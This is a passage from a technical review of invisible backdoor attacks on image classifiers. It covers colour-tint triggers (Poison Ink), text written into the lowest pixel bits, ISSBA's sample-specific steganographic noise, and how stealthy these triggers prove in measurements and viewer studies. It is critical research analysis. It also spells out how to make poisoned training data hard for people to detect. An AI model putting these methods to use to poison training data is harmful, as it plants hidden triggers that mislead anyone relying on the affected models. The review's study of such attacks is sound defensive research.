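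The SSIM limit barely restricts this kind of trigger. Adding a constant to every pixel changes the luminance term of the formula but not the contrast or structure terms, unless some pixels reach the end of the scale. If an area with an average brightness of 115 becomes 25 levels brighter, its SSIM is still 0.98.

A uniform tint is therefore inconspicuous at best, much like a reflection. Anyone comparing the picture with the original would notice the difference at once. Jiang and colleagues claim that the results look natural and show example pictures as support, but they report no test with viewers.

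The attack also works with a real camera when a coloured filter is placed in front of the lens. In photographs of a stop sign, its success rate was between 96% and 99% with three different filters. *Kaleidoscope*, which also uses red, green and blue filters as triggers, reports a success rate of more than 84% in the physical world under varying light and camera angles. Neither result applies to Poison Ink, because its hiding network has to alter a digital copy of each picture.

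The trigger can work without colour. On greyscale handwritten digits, Jiang and colleagues shifted only the brightness and got a success rate of 100%. But on colour photographs the classifier seems to rely on the tint, because removing the original colours and recolouring the images with another network cut the success rate to below 8%.

### Using the limits of colour vision

A reduced range of colours can also be a trigger. *BppAttack* (2022) rounds pixel values to fewer levels and uses dithering, which spreads the rounding errors over neighbouring pixels so that smooth areas don't break up into visible bands.

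Other designs add noise but measure or distribute it according to how people see colour. *Impart* (2024) limits the noise's L_2 norm and the resulting ΔE₀₀, a standard measure of how different two colours look, based on lightness, strength of colour and hue. The method first adjusts the noise to push pictures towards the target label, then reduces the colour difference until the noise stops working, and repeats these two steps.

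*Poison Ink* applies the same penalty to a change of 2 levels in blue as to a change of 2 levels in green, although people are less sensitive to blue. *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* (2025) makes the trigger stronger in the blue channel for this reason. This also inflates any similarity score computed on greyscale images, because blue makes up only 7% of the usual greyscale mix.

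Some later triggers also hide changes in busy areas of an image, but without colouring its contours. *As Student Rollouts Continue, Visual Backdoors Keep Growing* (2026) describes a patch that takes on some of its background's colour and carries a faint texture, which is stronger in pictures with more detail.

A trigger's colour can affect how well an attack works as well as how visible it is. *Color Matters* (2026) tested this using face masks and sunglasses as visible triggers on a hair-colour classifier that many devices train together. A white mask made the model label black hair as blond 91.70% of the time, compared with 84.70% for a black mask. In the opposite direction, the black mask succeeded 99.90% of the time and the white mask 91.30%. In both cases, the mask closer to the target hair colour worked better.

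It is not known whether the same holds for faint ink. In the test with ten colours, each label had its own colour, so a label's lower success rate might be due to an unsuitable ink or to the label being a harder target. Testing each label with all ten colours would distinguish these effects.

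## How can a hidden string of text act as a trigger?

In *Poison Ink*, a colour determines which label the classifier returns. A hidden string of text can do the same. Researchers have built such triggers with two forms of steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside an ordinary-looking file. In their 2019 paper, Li and colleagues write the text directly into the pixel values by a fixed rule. Li, Li and colleagues instead train a neural network to hide a string in each picture as noise.

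### Writing text into the lowest bits

Li and colleagues overwrite the lowest bits of a picture's colour values with the bits of a text. Each letter supplies eight bits, so "A" becomes 01000001. Once the program has overwritten every lowest bit, it returns to the start of the picture and continues with the second-lowest bits.

Li and colleagues usually hid the word "Apple" repeated 100 times, which is 500 characters, or 4,000 bits. A CIFAR-10 picture has only 3,072 colour values, so the text fills the lowest bit of every value, and the remaining 928 bits go into the second-lowest, where a flipped bit changes the value by 2. They allow up to four bits per value, so a picture of this size can hold at most 1,536 characters.

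The same text is too long to hide in the handwritten digits that Li and colleagues also used. Those pictures normally have 28 by 28 grey pixels, or 784 values, so the text's 4,000 bits would take up the five lowest bits of every value and the sixth of some. That would turn the black background a patchy grey, yet they report a nearly perfect PASS of 0.9994. They may have enlarged the digits, stored them as colour pictures or used a shorter text.

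### Longer text is easier to learn

On CIFAR-10, with a poison rate of 5%, a classifier needed 300 epochs (passes through the training set) of retraining to learn a trigger text of 200 characters, but 11 epochs to learn one of 600 characters.

Tripling the text from 200 to 600 characters makes the squared error in the picture six or seven times as large. This is because 200 characters reach only 1,600 of the 3,072 lowest bits, while 600 characters fill all of them and 1,728 of the second-lowest bits.

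Across many poisoned pictures, the hidden text acts like a fixed pattern only half a level high. About half the lowest bits in photographs are already 1, so writing a 1 raises a value by half a level on average, and writing a 0 lowers it by as much. The faintest random pattern that Wang and colleagues tried on CIFAR-10 was twice as high, and it worked 92.48% of the time. Text that spills over into the second-lowest bits shifts values by a full level on average, so it is easier to detect than text in the lowest bits.

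### Redirecting one class at a time

Li and colleagues tested this trigger on a fairly narrow task. Each backdoored model had to classify pictures from one source class as one target class, and the attack did not involve pictures from other classes. Ten classes give 90 such pairs, and they built a model for each.

On handwritten digits, the weakest pair was 2s meant to be classified as 6s, with an attack success rate of 68.22%. On CIFAR-10, the reported success rates were high for all 90 pairs. The tests on German traffic signs covered three pairs and included a useful control, in which the same kind of pictures had their labels changed but contained no hidden text.

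| Source and target | Attack success with text | Control without text |
|---|---|---|
| Stop sign to speed limit | 92.59% | 0% |
| Warning to stop sign | 98.89% | 2.05% |
| Speed limit to warning | 96.41% | 0% |

Wrong labels without the text had almost no effect, so the classifier must have responded to the text. In a separate test for a detector, Li and colleagues planted 43 text triggers in a traffic-sign model, one for each class. The triggers had an average success rate of 90.96%.

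The text was harder to learn than a small visible pattern but easier than a single bright pixel. Training a model to classify 4s as 7s took 5 epochs with the four-pixel pattern from *BadNets* and 20 with the text, both with 10% of the source class poisoned. The single pixel took 80 epochs with 50% poisoned.

### A watermark that survives a printer

Text hidden in a picture's lowest bits is fragile because almost any processing of the picture scrambles those bits. When Zhang and colleagues tested this trigger on ImageNet for their Poison Ink paper, rotating the poisoned pictures by 15 degrees cut its success rate from 97.32% to 0.92%.

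Watermarking researchers had already worked on hiding messages in images so that they survive distortion. Tancik, Mildenhall and Ng (2019) designed *StegaStamp* to hide web links in printed photographs, where a phone camera could read them like QR codes. One neural network, the encoder, takes a photograph and a 100-bit message and produces faint noise to add to the photograph. A second network, the decoder, takes the altered photograph and estimates each bit of the message.

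During training, a program distorts the picture between the encoder and the decoder. It tilts, blurs and recolours the picture, adds camera noise and compresses it, to imitate printing the photograph and photographing the print. The encoder can reduce the decoder's errors only by hiding the message in a form that survives these changes. When Tancik and colleagues tested the system with real printers, screens and cameras, the decoder recovered 98.7% of the bits. A version trained without the distortions did no better than guessing on printed photographs.

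The message has to be much stronger to survive. At 100 bits, StegaStamp's average PSNR was 28.50 dB, which corresponds to a typical change of nearly 10 levels out of 255. The "Apple" text puts 40 times as many bits into a far smaller picture, yet has a PSNR of about 47 dB and less than a seventieth of the squared error. Longer messages also reduce image quality, and at 200 bits StegaStamp's PSNR fell to 21.79 dB. Tancik and colleagues acknowledge that people can sometimes see the noise in large, smooth areas such as sky.

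### From watermark to trigger

Li, Li and colleagues used the StegaStamp design to make a trigger. Later papers call their attack the invisible sample-specific backdoor attack (ISSBA), or just SSBA.

The attacker chooses a string to represent the target label, such as the label's name or number, or a random character. The attacker uses an encoder to hide this string in some of the training pictures and gives those pictures the target label. The victim then trains a classifier on the data as usual. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker uses the same encoder to hide the same string in a new picture. The decoder is used only to train the encoder to hide strings that can be recovered from the picture.

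Four penalties, each with its own weight λ, shape the encoder:

L = λ_R L_R + λ_P L_P + λ_C L_C + λ_M L_M

- L_R is based on the L_2 norm of the noise and keeps the pixel changes small.
- L_P is the LPIPS distance between the clean and the encoded picture. It discourages changes that alter how the picture looks to a network trained on photographs.
- L_C comes from a critic, a third network that does the same job as the discriminator in *Poison Ink*.
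- L_M is the cross-entropy between the true message and the decoder's estimate. It grows when the decoder gets bits wrong, especially when it was confident about them.

Only the message penalty stops the encoder from returning the picture unchanged, much as the extractor does in *Poison Ink*.

The encoder takes account of the picture when it makes the noise, so the noise differs from picture to picture although the string stays the same. Li, Li and colleagues' rule that no two images may carry the same trigger has a formal version. Let G be the program that poisons a picture and T(G(x)) the trigger that the poisoned version of x contains. The attack is sample-specific if and only if

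T(G(x_i)) ≠ T(G(x_j)) for every pair of different pictures x_i and x_j

A fixed trigger does not meet this definition, but the definition is weak. Two triggers that differ in a single pixel would meet it, even if a classifier treated them as identical.

Text hidden in the lowest bits is hard to classify as either a fixed or a varying trigger. Every poisoned picture ends up with the same lowest bits, but the change needed to produce them depends on the picture's original bits, so it differs between almost any two pictures. If "trigger" means the added noise, as it does in Li, Li and colleagues' experiments, this older method also very nearly meets their definition of a trigger that varies from picture to picture.

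### How well it worked

Li, Li and colleagues tested the attack on 200 classes of ImageNet and on the faces of 100 people from MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of celebrity photographs. All the pictures were 224 by 224 pixels, and 10% of the training images carried the trigger.

| | ImageNet subset | MS-Celeb-1M subset |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 100,000 | 30,400 |
| Accuracy without poisoning | 85.8% | 97.3% |
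| Clean accuracy with the backdoor | 85.5% | 96.5% |
| Attack success, ResNet-18 | 99.5% | 100% |
| Attack success, VGG-16 | 98.6% | 100% |

A visible white square with a cross did about as well on ResNet-18, with success rates of 99.7% and 100%. Results were nearly the same for three other target labels. Success also stayed above 95% on both datasets at a poison rate of 2%, much lower than in the main tests. That rate amounts to 2,000 images for ImageNet and about 600 for the faces.

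Such high rates are less surprising given that the noise had a PSNR of 27 to 29 dB, which gives a classifier a much stronger signal than text hidden in the lowest bits.

### Swapping the noise between pictures

If each trigger is specific to one picture, it should not work on another. Li, Li and colleagues tested this by taking the noise the encoder had made for one test picture and adding it to a different one.

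| | Noise made for the same picture | Noise made for another picture |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet subset | 99.5% | 23.3% |
| MS-Celeb-1M subset | 100% | 98.1% |

On ImageNet the noise mostly stopped working, but 23.3% of the borrowed triggers still produced the target label. That is still a lot, because an unpoisoned model gave that label to practically none of the pictures with triggers.

On faces, noise made for a different image worked almost as well as noise made for the image itself. The noise may still differ from face to face, so the attack can meet the formal definition of a sample-specific trigger. But an attacker could probably reuse the noise from one face on most others, which makes it close to a fixed trigger in practice.

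Li, Li and colleagues suggest that this happens because faces resemble each other. That is plausible, particularly since they aligned and cropped the photographs so that the eyes and mouth sit in about the same place. An encoder that adapts its noise to the picture would then produce similar noise for every face. The pictures in ImageNet are much less alike, since one may show a snake in grass and the next a teapot.

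Each dataset in this experiment had its own encoder, so another possible explanation is that the one trained on faces learned to adapt less. Repeating the swap on faces with the encoder trained on ImageNet would help to tell the two explanations apart. It would also help to check whether the decoder can still read the string after a swap. If it can't, the string depends on the noise and the picture together, and the classifier may fail for the same reason.

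### Other encoders and other pictures

In a different test, Li, Li and colleagues swapped the encoders, using each one to poison the other dataset. The encoder trained on faces had a success rate of 99.4% on ImageNet, and the one trained on ImageNet had a success rate of 99.5% on faces. An encoder therefore doesn't need to be trained on the same kind of image as the victim model.

They also hid the string in 1,000 photographs from Microsoft COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and in 1,000 squares of random noise, all unlike any picture in the training data. Both backdoored classifiers gave the target label to at least 99.9% of them. The photographs are good evidence that the trigger works whatever the picture shows. The squares are weaker evidence, because a classifier may give them all the same label anyway, and the results don't show how the classifiers labelled them without the string.

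### Does the classifier read the string?

Li, Li and colleagues describe the classifier as learning a link between the string and the target label, but their experiments don't establish this. Only the poisoned pictures have passed through the encoder, so a classifier could learn to assign the target label by detecting the encoder's typical noise, regardless of which string was encoded.

Hiding a different string with the same encoder would test whether the classifier responds to the specific string or to the encoder's noise in general, in which case it would still return the target label. Zhang and colleagues' experiment with ten colours of ink provides this kind of evidence for Poison Ink, and a similar experiment with ten strings would provide it for ISSBA.

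If the classifier decodes the hidden string, the trigger is a single message that takes a different form in each picture. If it detects only the encoder's style, all the pictures share a feature that a network can detect, and the trigger is less specific to each picture than the definition implies. The high success of borrowed noise on faces fits the second account slightly better, but it doesn't rule out the first, since similar noise could carry the same string in every face.

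### Two results for text in the lowest bits

Published results on CIFAR-10 conflict for both string triggers. For text in the lowest bits, Li and colleagues report a success rate of 96.6%, while Zhang and colleagues measured 14.93%. The lower figure is not far above the roughly 10% expected in Zhang and colleagues' tests from a trigger with no effect.

Clean accuracy fell to 87.86%, compared with 91.41% for an unpoisoned model, which confirms that the classifier didn't learn the trigger. All six other attacks in the same test kept it above 91%. A classifier that can't detect the text is trained on 5,000 pictures whose wrong labels match nothing it can detect, and those errors reduce its accuracy on ordinary pictures. Poisoning 10% of the images instead of 1% raised the attack's success rate, averaged over several kinds of distortion, only from 10.32% to 15.76%.

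The two experiments were very different, however:

| | Li and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | One class to one other | Every class to one label |
| Poisoned images | 4% of the source class (200) | 10% of the training set (5,000) |
| Classifier | ResNet-18, already trained | VGG-19, newly trained |
| Text | 500 characters, with 928 bits in the second-lowest place | Lowest bits only, judging by the PSNR |
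| Random distortion of triggered training images | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Attack success | 96.6% | 14.93% |

The number of poisoned images can't explain the gap, since Zhang and colleagues used 25 times as many. Too little training is also an unlikely cause, because they trained for at least 200 epochs.

The text itself is a better candidate. Zhang and colleagues write that they used the default settings of the attacks they compared. But 500 characters should give a PSNR of about 47 dB on CIFAR-10, and they report 51.13 dB, the value for text that exactly fills the lowest bits. Li and colleagues' text would then have more than twice the squared error, and its extra bits are the ones that are easiest to detect. (The visual scores don't bear this out: Li and colleagues' PASS of 0.9997 is slightly better than Zhang and colleagues' SSIM of 0.9991. Different programs produced the two scores,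 so the comparison is rough.)

The distortions probably matter as well. Zhang and colleagues randomly distorted the triggered training pictures to make every attack more robust. This helps when the trigger can survive distortion, but rotating or resizing a picture mixes neighbouring values and wipes out text in the lowest bits. The classifier would therefore have been trained on many pictures with the target label and no usable trigger.

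Zhang and colleagues suggest that the classifier treated the text as random noise and ignored it. This is reasonable for small pictures, but on ImageNet, with the same kind of training, the text worked 97.32% of the time. ImageNet pictures have 49 times as many values as the small ones. Wang and colleagues' argument about faint patterns implies that the trigger should therefore stand out about seven times as clearly from the picture's own variation. A pattern half a level high may be just too faint to detect at 32 by 32 pixels but easy to detect at 224 by 224.

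So both results could be right. Li and colleagues had an easier task and a stronger trigger, and Zhang and colleagues trained their model in a way that made such a fragile trigger harder to learn. These two experiments don't show which difference mattered most. It would help most to know the success rate of the 500-character text in Zhang and colleagues' experiment without the distortions.

### Two results for ISSBA

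The conflicting evidence on ISSBA is more lopsided. The only evidence on one side is Zhang and colleagues' remark that it failed on CIFAR-10, and they give no figures for its success or the strength of the noise.

Li, Li and colleagues can't settle the matter, because all their own tests used pictures of 224 by 224 pixels. But papers on defences often need a working ISSBA backdoor to test against, and they report its success before the defence is applied:

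- *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* (2023) gives 100% on CIFAR-10, with a clean accuracy of 94.3%.
- *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023) gives 94.09% at a poison rate of 5%.
- *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) gives 97.06% in what appears to be the same setting, and 87.84% for a harder version in which the target label depends on the picture's true class.
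- *SCALE-UP* (2023) reports at least 99%, but its researchers deliberately used a large number of poisoned images to get there.

These results, together with the 98.6% in the tests for *Spy-Watermark*, show that ISSBA can work on CIFAR-10, but they may not be five independent confirmations. Research groups often share code, and *BackdoorBench*, for example, offers poisoned datasets for download, so some of these papers could have used the same encoder or even the same pictures.

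The strength of the noise is again a likely reason the attack failed for Zhang and colleagues. StegaStamp spreads 100 bits over 480,000 colour values, but a CIFAR-10 picture has only 3,072, so the encoder has to change each value more or hide fewer bits. The noise in the *Spy-Watermark* tests was strong, and Zhang and colleagues may have used a fainter version.

The type of classifier could also have contributed. *BackdoorBench* compared three networks and found that ISSBA and two other input-dependent triggers generally did worst on a version of VGG-19. The other two networks have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and *BackdoorBench* suggests that these may amplify the trigger's signal. Zhang and colleagues used VGG-19 by default, whereas *SCALE-UP* and the sharpness paper used residual networks. The type of classifier can't be the whole explanation, since VGG-16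 learned ISSBA well on the larger ImageNet pictures.

Some evidence suggests that classifiers learn this kind of trigger less robustly. *BackdoorBench* measured how quickly a backdoored model's error on triggered pictures grows when its weights change slightly. The error grew slowly for most fixed triggers, but it could grow very fast for ISSBA and other input-dependent triggers, and also for the plain patch from *BadNets*. A classifier might be more likely to fail to learn a backdoor that depends on such precise weights when the training procedure changes, but the benchmark did not test that directly.

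## Which triggers change an image least, and which do people notice?

Text hidden in the lowest bits changes a picture by less than one level out of 255 on average, while a reflection can change it by nearly 40. These figures come from PSNR values, which are hard to picture in decibels. The root-mean-square (RMS) change is easier to picture. It is an average that gives large changes extra weight, and its unit is the ordinary brightness level:

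RMS change = 255 / 10^(PSNR/20)

The table applies this formula to published PSNR values, with the smallest changes first. A dash means that the paper gives no figure.

| Trigger | Measured by | Images | PSNR | RMS change | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the lowest bits | Zhang and colleagues | ImageNet | 51.14 dB | 0.7 levels | 0.9975 | 0.0003 |
| Faint white square | Li, Li and colleagues | ImageNet | 45.81 dB | 1.3 levels | – | – |
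| Poison Ink | Zhang and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 42.95 dB | 1.8 levels | 0.9961 | 0.0001 |
| Poison Ink | Zhang and colleagues | ImageNet | 41.62 dB | 2.1 levels | 0.9915 | 0.0020 |
| Static mask | Zhang and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 38.94 dB | 2.9 levels | 0.9884 | 0.0001 |
| Static mask | Zhang and colleagues | ImageNet | 38.65 dB | 3.0 levels | 0.9665 | 0.0022 |
| Poison Ink | Zhang and colleagues | GTSRB | 38.05 dB | 3.2 levels | 0.9965 | 0.0001 |
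| WaNet | Zhang and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 32.15 dB | 6.3 levels | 0.9822 | 0.0042 |
| ISSBA | Li, Li and colleagues | MS-Celeb-1M | 28.66 dB | 9.4 levels | – | – |
| ISSBA | Li, Li and colleagues | ImageNet | 27.20 dB | 11.1 levels | – | – |
| BadNets patch | Zhang and colleagues | ImageNet | 27.03 dB | 11.4 levels | 0.9921 | 0.0149 |
| Stripes | Zhang and colleagues | ImageNet | 25.12 dB | 14.1 levels | 0.8988 | 0.0532 |
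| Refool | Liu and colleagues | GTSRB | 24.98 dB | 14.4 levels | 0.828 | – |
| Refool | Zhang and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 19.38 dB | 27.4 levels | 0.8243 | 0.0397 |
| Blended pattern | Zhang and colleagues | ImageNet | 19.18 dB | 28.0 levels | 0.7921 | 0.2097 |
| Refool | Zhang and colleagues | ImageNet | 16.59 dB | 37.8 levels | 0.7701 | 0.2461 |

Two of Zhang and colleagues' measurements in the table can be checked by calculation, and both match. Barni and colleagues' formula gives their stripes an RMS of 14.1 levels, and Liao and colleagues' static mask should have an RMS change of 3.0 levels at the fainter of its two strengths.

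### How large is a reflection?

Refool's size depends on who measured it. Liu and colleagues' PSNR implies a change of 14 levels and Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet figure implies 38, which is nearly seven times the squared error. (The mean squared error that Liu and colleagues report for the same pictures implies only 9 levels, one of several inconsistencies in their figures.)

The two groups used different images, so some of the gap may be real. But they also disagree about whether Refool changes a picture more than the stripes do. On Chinese traffic signs, Liu and colleagues give a mean squared error of 202 for the stripes and 75 for Refool. Zhang and colleagues' PSNR values correspond to errors of 200 for the stripes, but about 750 for Refool on CIFAR-10 and 1,430 on ImageNet. The rough estimate of 1,000 from Refool's image equation falls between their two Refool values, which makes those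 values more plausible.

### Invisible triggers with large norms

An "invisible" trigger need not have a small norm. By RMS, ISSBA's noise changes an ImageNet picture about as much as the BadNets patch does. Li, Li and colleagues also report the largest single change in each picture, which averages 83 levels, or a third of the brightness range. On faces, the RMS change was smaller, but the largest change averaged 91 levels. If the noise followed a bell curve with an RMS of 11 levels, its largest value in a picture of this size would be about 50, so the encoder evidently makes the noise much stronger in some places than in others.

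Small-norm noise is missing from the table because Li and colleagues give no PSNR for it and the units of their norms are unclear. Their PASS and LPIPS scores are also less impressive than they first appear. They compared the noise triggers only with the large Trojaning patch, and compared only the text trigger with the tiny BadNets pattern. Combining the two sets of results gives this for German traffic signs:

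| Trigger | PASS | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Text in the lowest bits | 0.9997 | 0.0001 |
| L_2 noise | 0.9911 | 0.0062 |
| BadNets pattern | 0.9695 | 0.0214 |
| L_0 noise | 0.9614 | 0.0257 |
| L_infinity noise | 0.8904 | 0.0286 |

Two of the three noise triggers therefore did worse on both PASS and LPIPS than the BadNets pattern, which is not considered invisible. On CIFAR-10, the same two beat the BadNets pattern on PASS but not on LPIPS. Li and colleagues did not test any of their triggers on people.

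### Choosing between a clean picture and its copy

In their Poison Ink paper, Zhang and colleagues tested triggers on people, including Li and colleagues' text trigger but not their noise trigger. Thirty volunteers saw 50 pairs of pictures per attack and tried to pick the clean one in each pair. Guessing would give a fooling rate of 50%.

| Trigger | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Poison Ink | 53.33% (32/60) | 46.67% (28/60) |
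| Text in the lowest bits | 51.67% (31/60) | 43.33% (26/60) |
| Static mask | 38.33% (23/60) | 16.67% (10/60) |
| Refool, stripes, blended pattern, BadNets patch | 0% | 0% |

The fractions are not in the paper. They are included here because every published rate is a whole number of sixtieths, which is odd for a study with 1,500 answers per attack. Only about one in 25 of the possible counts of wrong answers out of 1,500 gives such a rate, so all six non-zero rates are very unlikely to do so by chance. If the 50 pairs were split evenly between the two datasets, each rate would come from 750 answers, and 38.33% would require 287.5 wrong answers.

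The zeros are also suspicious, because people occasionally click on the wrong picture. With 1,500 answers for each of the four visible triggers, nobody made a mistake in at least 6,000 choices.

The simplest explanation is that each rate comes from 60 answers, perhaps two from each volunteer. A larger multiple of 60, such as 300, is possible, but the pattern would then be more of a coincidence. With 60 answers, chance can easily move a rate by 13 points either way, compared with 2.5 points with 1,500 answers.

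With 60 answers per rate, Poison Ink would lead the text trigger on ImageNet by a single answer, and the static mask's 38.33% would no longer be clearly different from guessing. Poison Ink's rates would be consistent with a trigger that nobody notices, but also with one that nearly a fifth of viewers notice on ImageNet and nearly a third notice on CIFAR-10. The fooling rates of zero would still be informative, because a true rate much above 5% would rarely produce no errors in 60 answers.

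### Where the scores and the viewers disagree

On ImageNet, the BadNets patch had an SSIM of 0.9921, slightly better than Poison Ink's 0.9915, but it fooled nobody. SSIM averages over all the windows in a picture, and a small patch affects only a few of them. The patch scored clearly worse than Poison Ink on both PSNR and LPIPS, which matches what people saw.

PSNR can fail in the same way when the patch is faint. Li, Li and colleagues blended a white square with a cross into the corner of each picture at a tenth of full strength. Its PSNR was 45.8 dB, far better than ISSBA's 27.2 dB, yet they found the square still quite obvious, especially on a dark background. Their judgement favours ISSBA, their own attack, but a rough calculation supports it. A PSNR of 45.8 dB corresponds to a root-mean-square change of 1.3 levels over the whole picture. The square covers 20 by 20 pixels of a 224 by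 224 picture, or 0.8% of the area, and all of the change is inside it. The change there is therefore about 15 levels, and the PSNR would be only about 25 dB. On a black background, the white parts of the square become about 25 levels brighter.

Attacks with the same name can also differ greatly in strength. Zhang and colleagues tested a blended pattern too, but theirs had about 460 times the squared error of this square.

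The static mask is less visible on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet by PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS, but people noticed it much more often on CIFAR-10. If some viewers see the trigger and the rest guess, the fooling rates imply that about two thirds noticed it on CIFAR-10 and under a quarter on ImageNet. Even with 60 answers per rate, this difference is too large to put down to chance. The likely reason is that people have to enlarge a 32 by 32 pixel picture to examine it, which turns a fine grid of dots into a coarse one, and the scores don't account for this.

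### Judging pictures one at a time

*Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-Specific, and Compatible Triggers* argues against defining stealth as the lack of a visible difference from the clean original, because inspectors rarely have it. Its harness study and the *WaNet* study each tested several triggers on 40 participants, who first learned how the attacks worked and did not see the pictures in pairs. For each attack, the harness study used 10 poisoned and 10 clean pictures, and the WaNet study used 25 of each.

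The table gives the share of pictures that people judged to be poisoned. If people could not tell poisoned pictures from clean ones, the two columns would match.

| Study | Trigger | Poisoned pictures flagged | Clean pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| *WaNet* | Stripes | 97.3% | 2.6% |
| *WaNet* | Blended pattern | 98.6% | 10.1% |
| *WaNet* | Patch | 91.3% | 6.1% |
| *WaNet* | Refool | 97.7% | 13.1% |
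| *WaNet* | WaNet | 61.4% | 17.4% |
| Harness study | Stripes | 99.0% | 1.3% |
| Harness study | Blended pattern | 98.0% | 1.8% |
| Harness study | BppAttack | 86.2% | 29.0% |
| Harness study | ISSBA | 66.3% | 34.8% |
| Harness study | WaNet | 57.7% | 28.5% |
| Harness study | Harness | 41.5% | 44.0% |

The stripes were easy to spot in both studies, as they had been in Zhang and colleagues' test. Briefed viewers find them nearly every time, although Barni and colleagues described them as almost invisible.

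ISSBA's developers wrote that its pictures still look natural to a human inspector, but did not test this with viewers. In the harness study, briefed viewers caught two thirds of these pictures and wrongly flagged a third of the clean ones, which is better than chance. ISSBA's noise is far harder to notice than the stripes, although the table of measured changes lists similar RMS changes for the two. This comparison assumes the harness study used ISSBA at about its original strength. Noise that varies with the picture is probably easier to mistake for texture or poor image quality than regular bands are.

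WaNet shows the same mismatch between pixel changes and visibility. It bends images slightly, which changes many pixel values, but viewers missed about 40% of the bent pictures in both studies. In the WaNet study, people most often detected a circular sign that was no longer quite round and a sign with a slightly curved edge. Traffic signs may be an unusually hard test for this trigger because people know what shape they should be.

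### Would an inspector accept a reflection?

Refool's fooling rate was 0% in Zhang and colleagues' test, as one would expect, because a reflection is obvious beside the clean picture. The usual reply is that a real inspector would see only the picture with the reflection and accept it as natural, but Liu and colleagues did not test this on viewers.

The *WaNet* study comes closest to testing it, and only 2.3% of Refool's pictures with reflections passed as genuine. However, the participants knew that a reflection meant a picture was poisoned. The clean version of each sign was also in the same set of 50, so they could have compared the two from memory. An inspector who knew nothing about the attack might have accepted many more.

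The results for clean pictures support this a little. People wrongly flagged 13.1% of these pictures when looking for reflections, more than when looking for patches, stripes or blended patterns. Some of the ordinary signs may have had glare that looked like a trigger.

A fairer test would follow the harness study, which mixed pictures containing artificial harnesses with photographs of real ones. People accepted 58.5% of the artificial harnesses as genuine and flagged 44% of the real ones, so they could not tell them apart. A test of Refool would mix its images with real photographs taken through glass. A second group of viewers could receive no briefing and report anything odd, which is closer to what an inspector does.

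Even a convincing reflection could attract attention if it appeared too often. In their main experiments, Liu and colleagues added reflections to a fifth of the target class's images. Someone looking through a folder of stop signs might accept one reflection as natural but wonder why so many images had them. A test that shows images from all classes in random order would not reveal this problem.

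### Newer tests with viewers

More recent papers mostly test new triggers, and their results are hard to combine because each uses its own measure. *Megatron* (2024), an attack on image classifiers called vision transformers, used two tests. Volunteers first rated the similarity of clean and poisoned pictures, shown side by side, from 1 to 5. More than half of the poisoned pictures averaged above 4.9. In the other test, volunteers tried to pick the poisoned picture from each pair, and for about half of the pictures they were right less than 48% of the time.

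That second result is what guessing would produce for a typical picture. It doesn't show how easily people recognised the other half, though, and a few of the most noticeable images may expose an attacker who poisons hundreds.

*Is It Possible to Backdoor Face Forgery Detection with Natural Triggers?* (2024) asked 22 people which pictures looked poisoned. Its triggers use facial features, such as the region around the mouth, to mislead software that detects fake faces. The paper concludes that these triggers are much stealthier than most earlier ones and that WaNet is also hard to notice. It measures stealth by the share of poisoned pictures that people flagged, which depends partly on how readily they flag any picture. In the harness study, people flagged between 1.3% and 44% of the clean pictures, depending on which trigger they were looking for.

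The picture itself can also help to hide a trigger. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* used pictures made by an image generator, and viewers did no better than chance at finding one poisoned picture among five. The attack adds its trigger partway through generation, and the remaining steps make it less visible. The paper also argues that flaws in generated pictures make a trigger harder to identify. The same amount of change might therefore be easier to spot in a photograph without such flaws.

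Developers of new triggers ran all of these studies and chose how strong to make the rival triggers, and their own trigger usually came out as the hardest to notice. Of the winning triggers, WaNet has the best support, because the team behind the harness study had no stake in its success and still found it hard to spot. Poison Ink has no outside support in these studies, because neither the harness study nor the WaNet study included it. Its fooling rates of about 50% come from one small test by Zhang and colleagues.

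## What does stealth cost in attack success?

An invisible trigger might work less often than a visible one, stop working once somebody flips, resizes or rotates the picture, or need more poisoned training images. Zhang and colleagues tested all three possibilities in their Poison Ink paper by running seven attacks under the same conditions. One of the seven was their own attack, Poison Ink, so their results need checking against other groups' tests.

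### Success on untouched pictures

Zhang and colleagues found that stealth barely reduced attack success when 10% of the training images were poisoned and pictures were left unaltered after the trigger was added. On ImageNet, all seven attacks succeeded more than 97% of the time. Text in the lowest bits, the faintest trigger, had the lowest success rate at 97.32%, less than three points behind the visible BadNets patch. On CIFAR-10 the text failed, as described earlier, but Poison Ink reached 99.92%. Refool reached only 93.87%, although it is easy to see beside the original.

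However, a test in which nearly every attack scores close to 100% can hide real differences between attacks. A 10% poisoning rate is high, amounting to 5,000 images on CIFAR-10 and more than 12,000 on the ImageNet subset.

### Resizing and rotating

The differences were much larger when Zhang and colleagues transformed the triggered pictures before giving them to the classifier. These are the attack success rates on ImageNet, in per cent:

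| Trigger | Untouched | Shrunk and padded | Rotated by 15° | Cropped and resized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the lowest bits | 97.32 | 11.12 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Static mask | 99.94 | 53.94 | 1.04 | 0.90 |
| BadNets patch | 100 | 31.46 | 6.08 | 55.34 |
| Stripes | 100 | 51.84 | 54.20 | 68.94 |
| Blended pattern | 99.98 | 96.40 | 69.72 | 89.46 |
| Refool | 99.36 | 98.70 | 92.00 | 92.24 |
| Poison Ink | 98.48 | 98.20 | 96.10 | 96.12 |

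With 100 classes, a trigger that did nothing would score about 1%, so rotation completely disabled the text and the static mask. Flipping is not in the table because it changed no success rate by more than 0.2 points. The classifiers had trained on randomly distorted copies of the triggered pictures, probably including flipped ones.

A trigger's fragility depends on more than how faint it is. The two most fragile triggers are faint, but Poison Ink is also faint and survived best. The BadNets patch is plainly visible, yet its attack success still fell to 6.08%, perhaps because a 15-degree rotation moves the corners of a square image out of the frame.

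The fineness of the pattern is a better explanation. Rotating or resizing a picture blends neighbouring pixels, which damages the static mask as well as the text. Reflections and blended images have larger shapes that survive this. The results on CIFAR-10 mostly agree:

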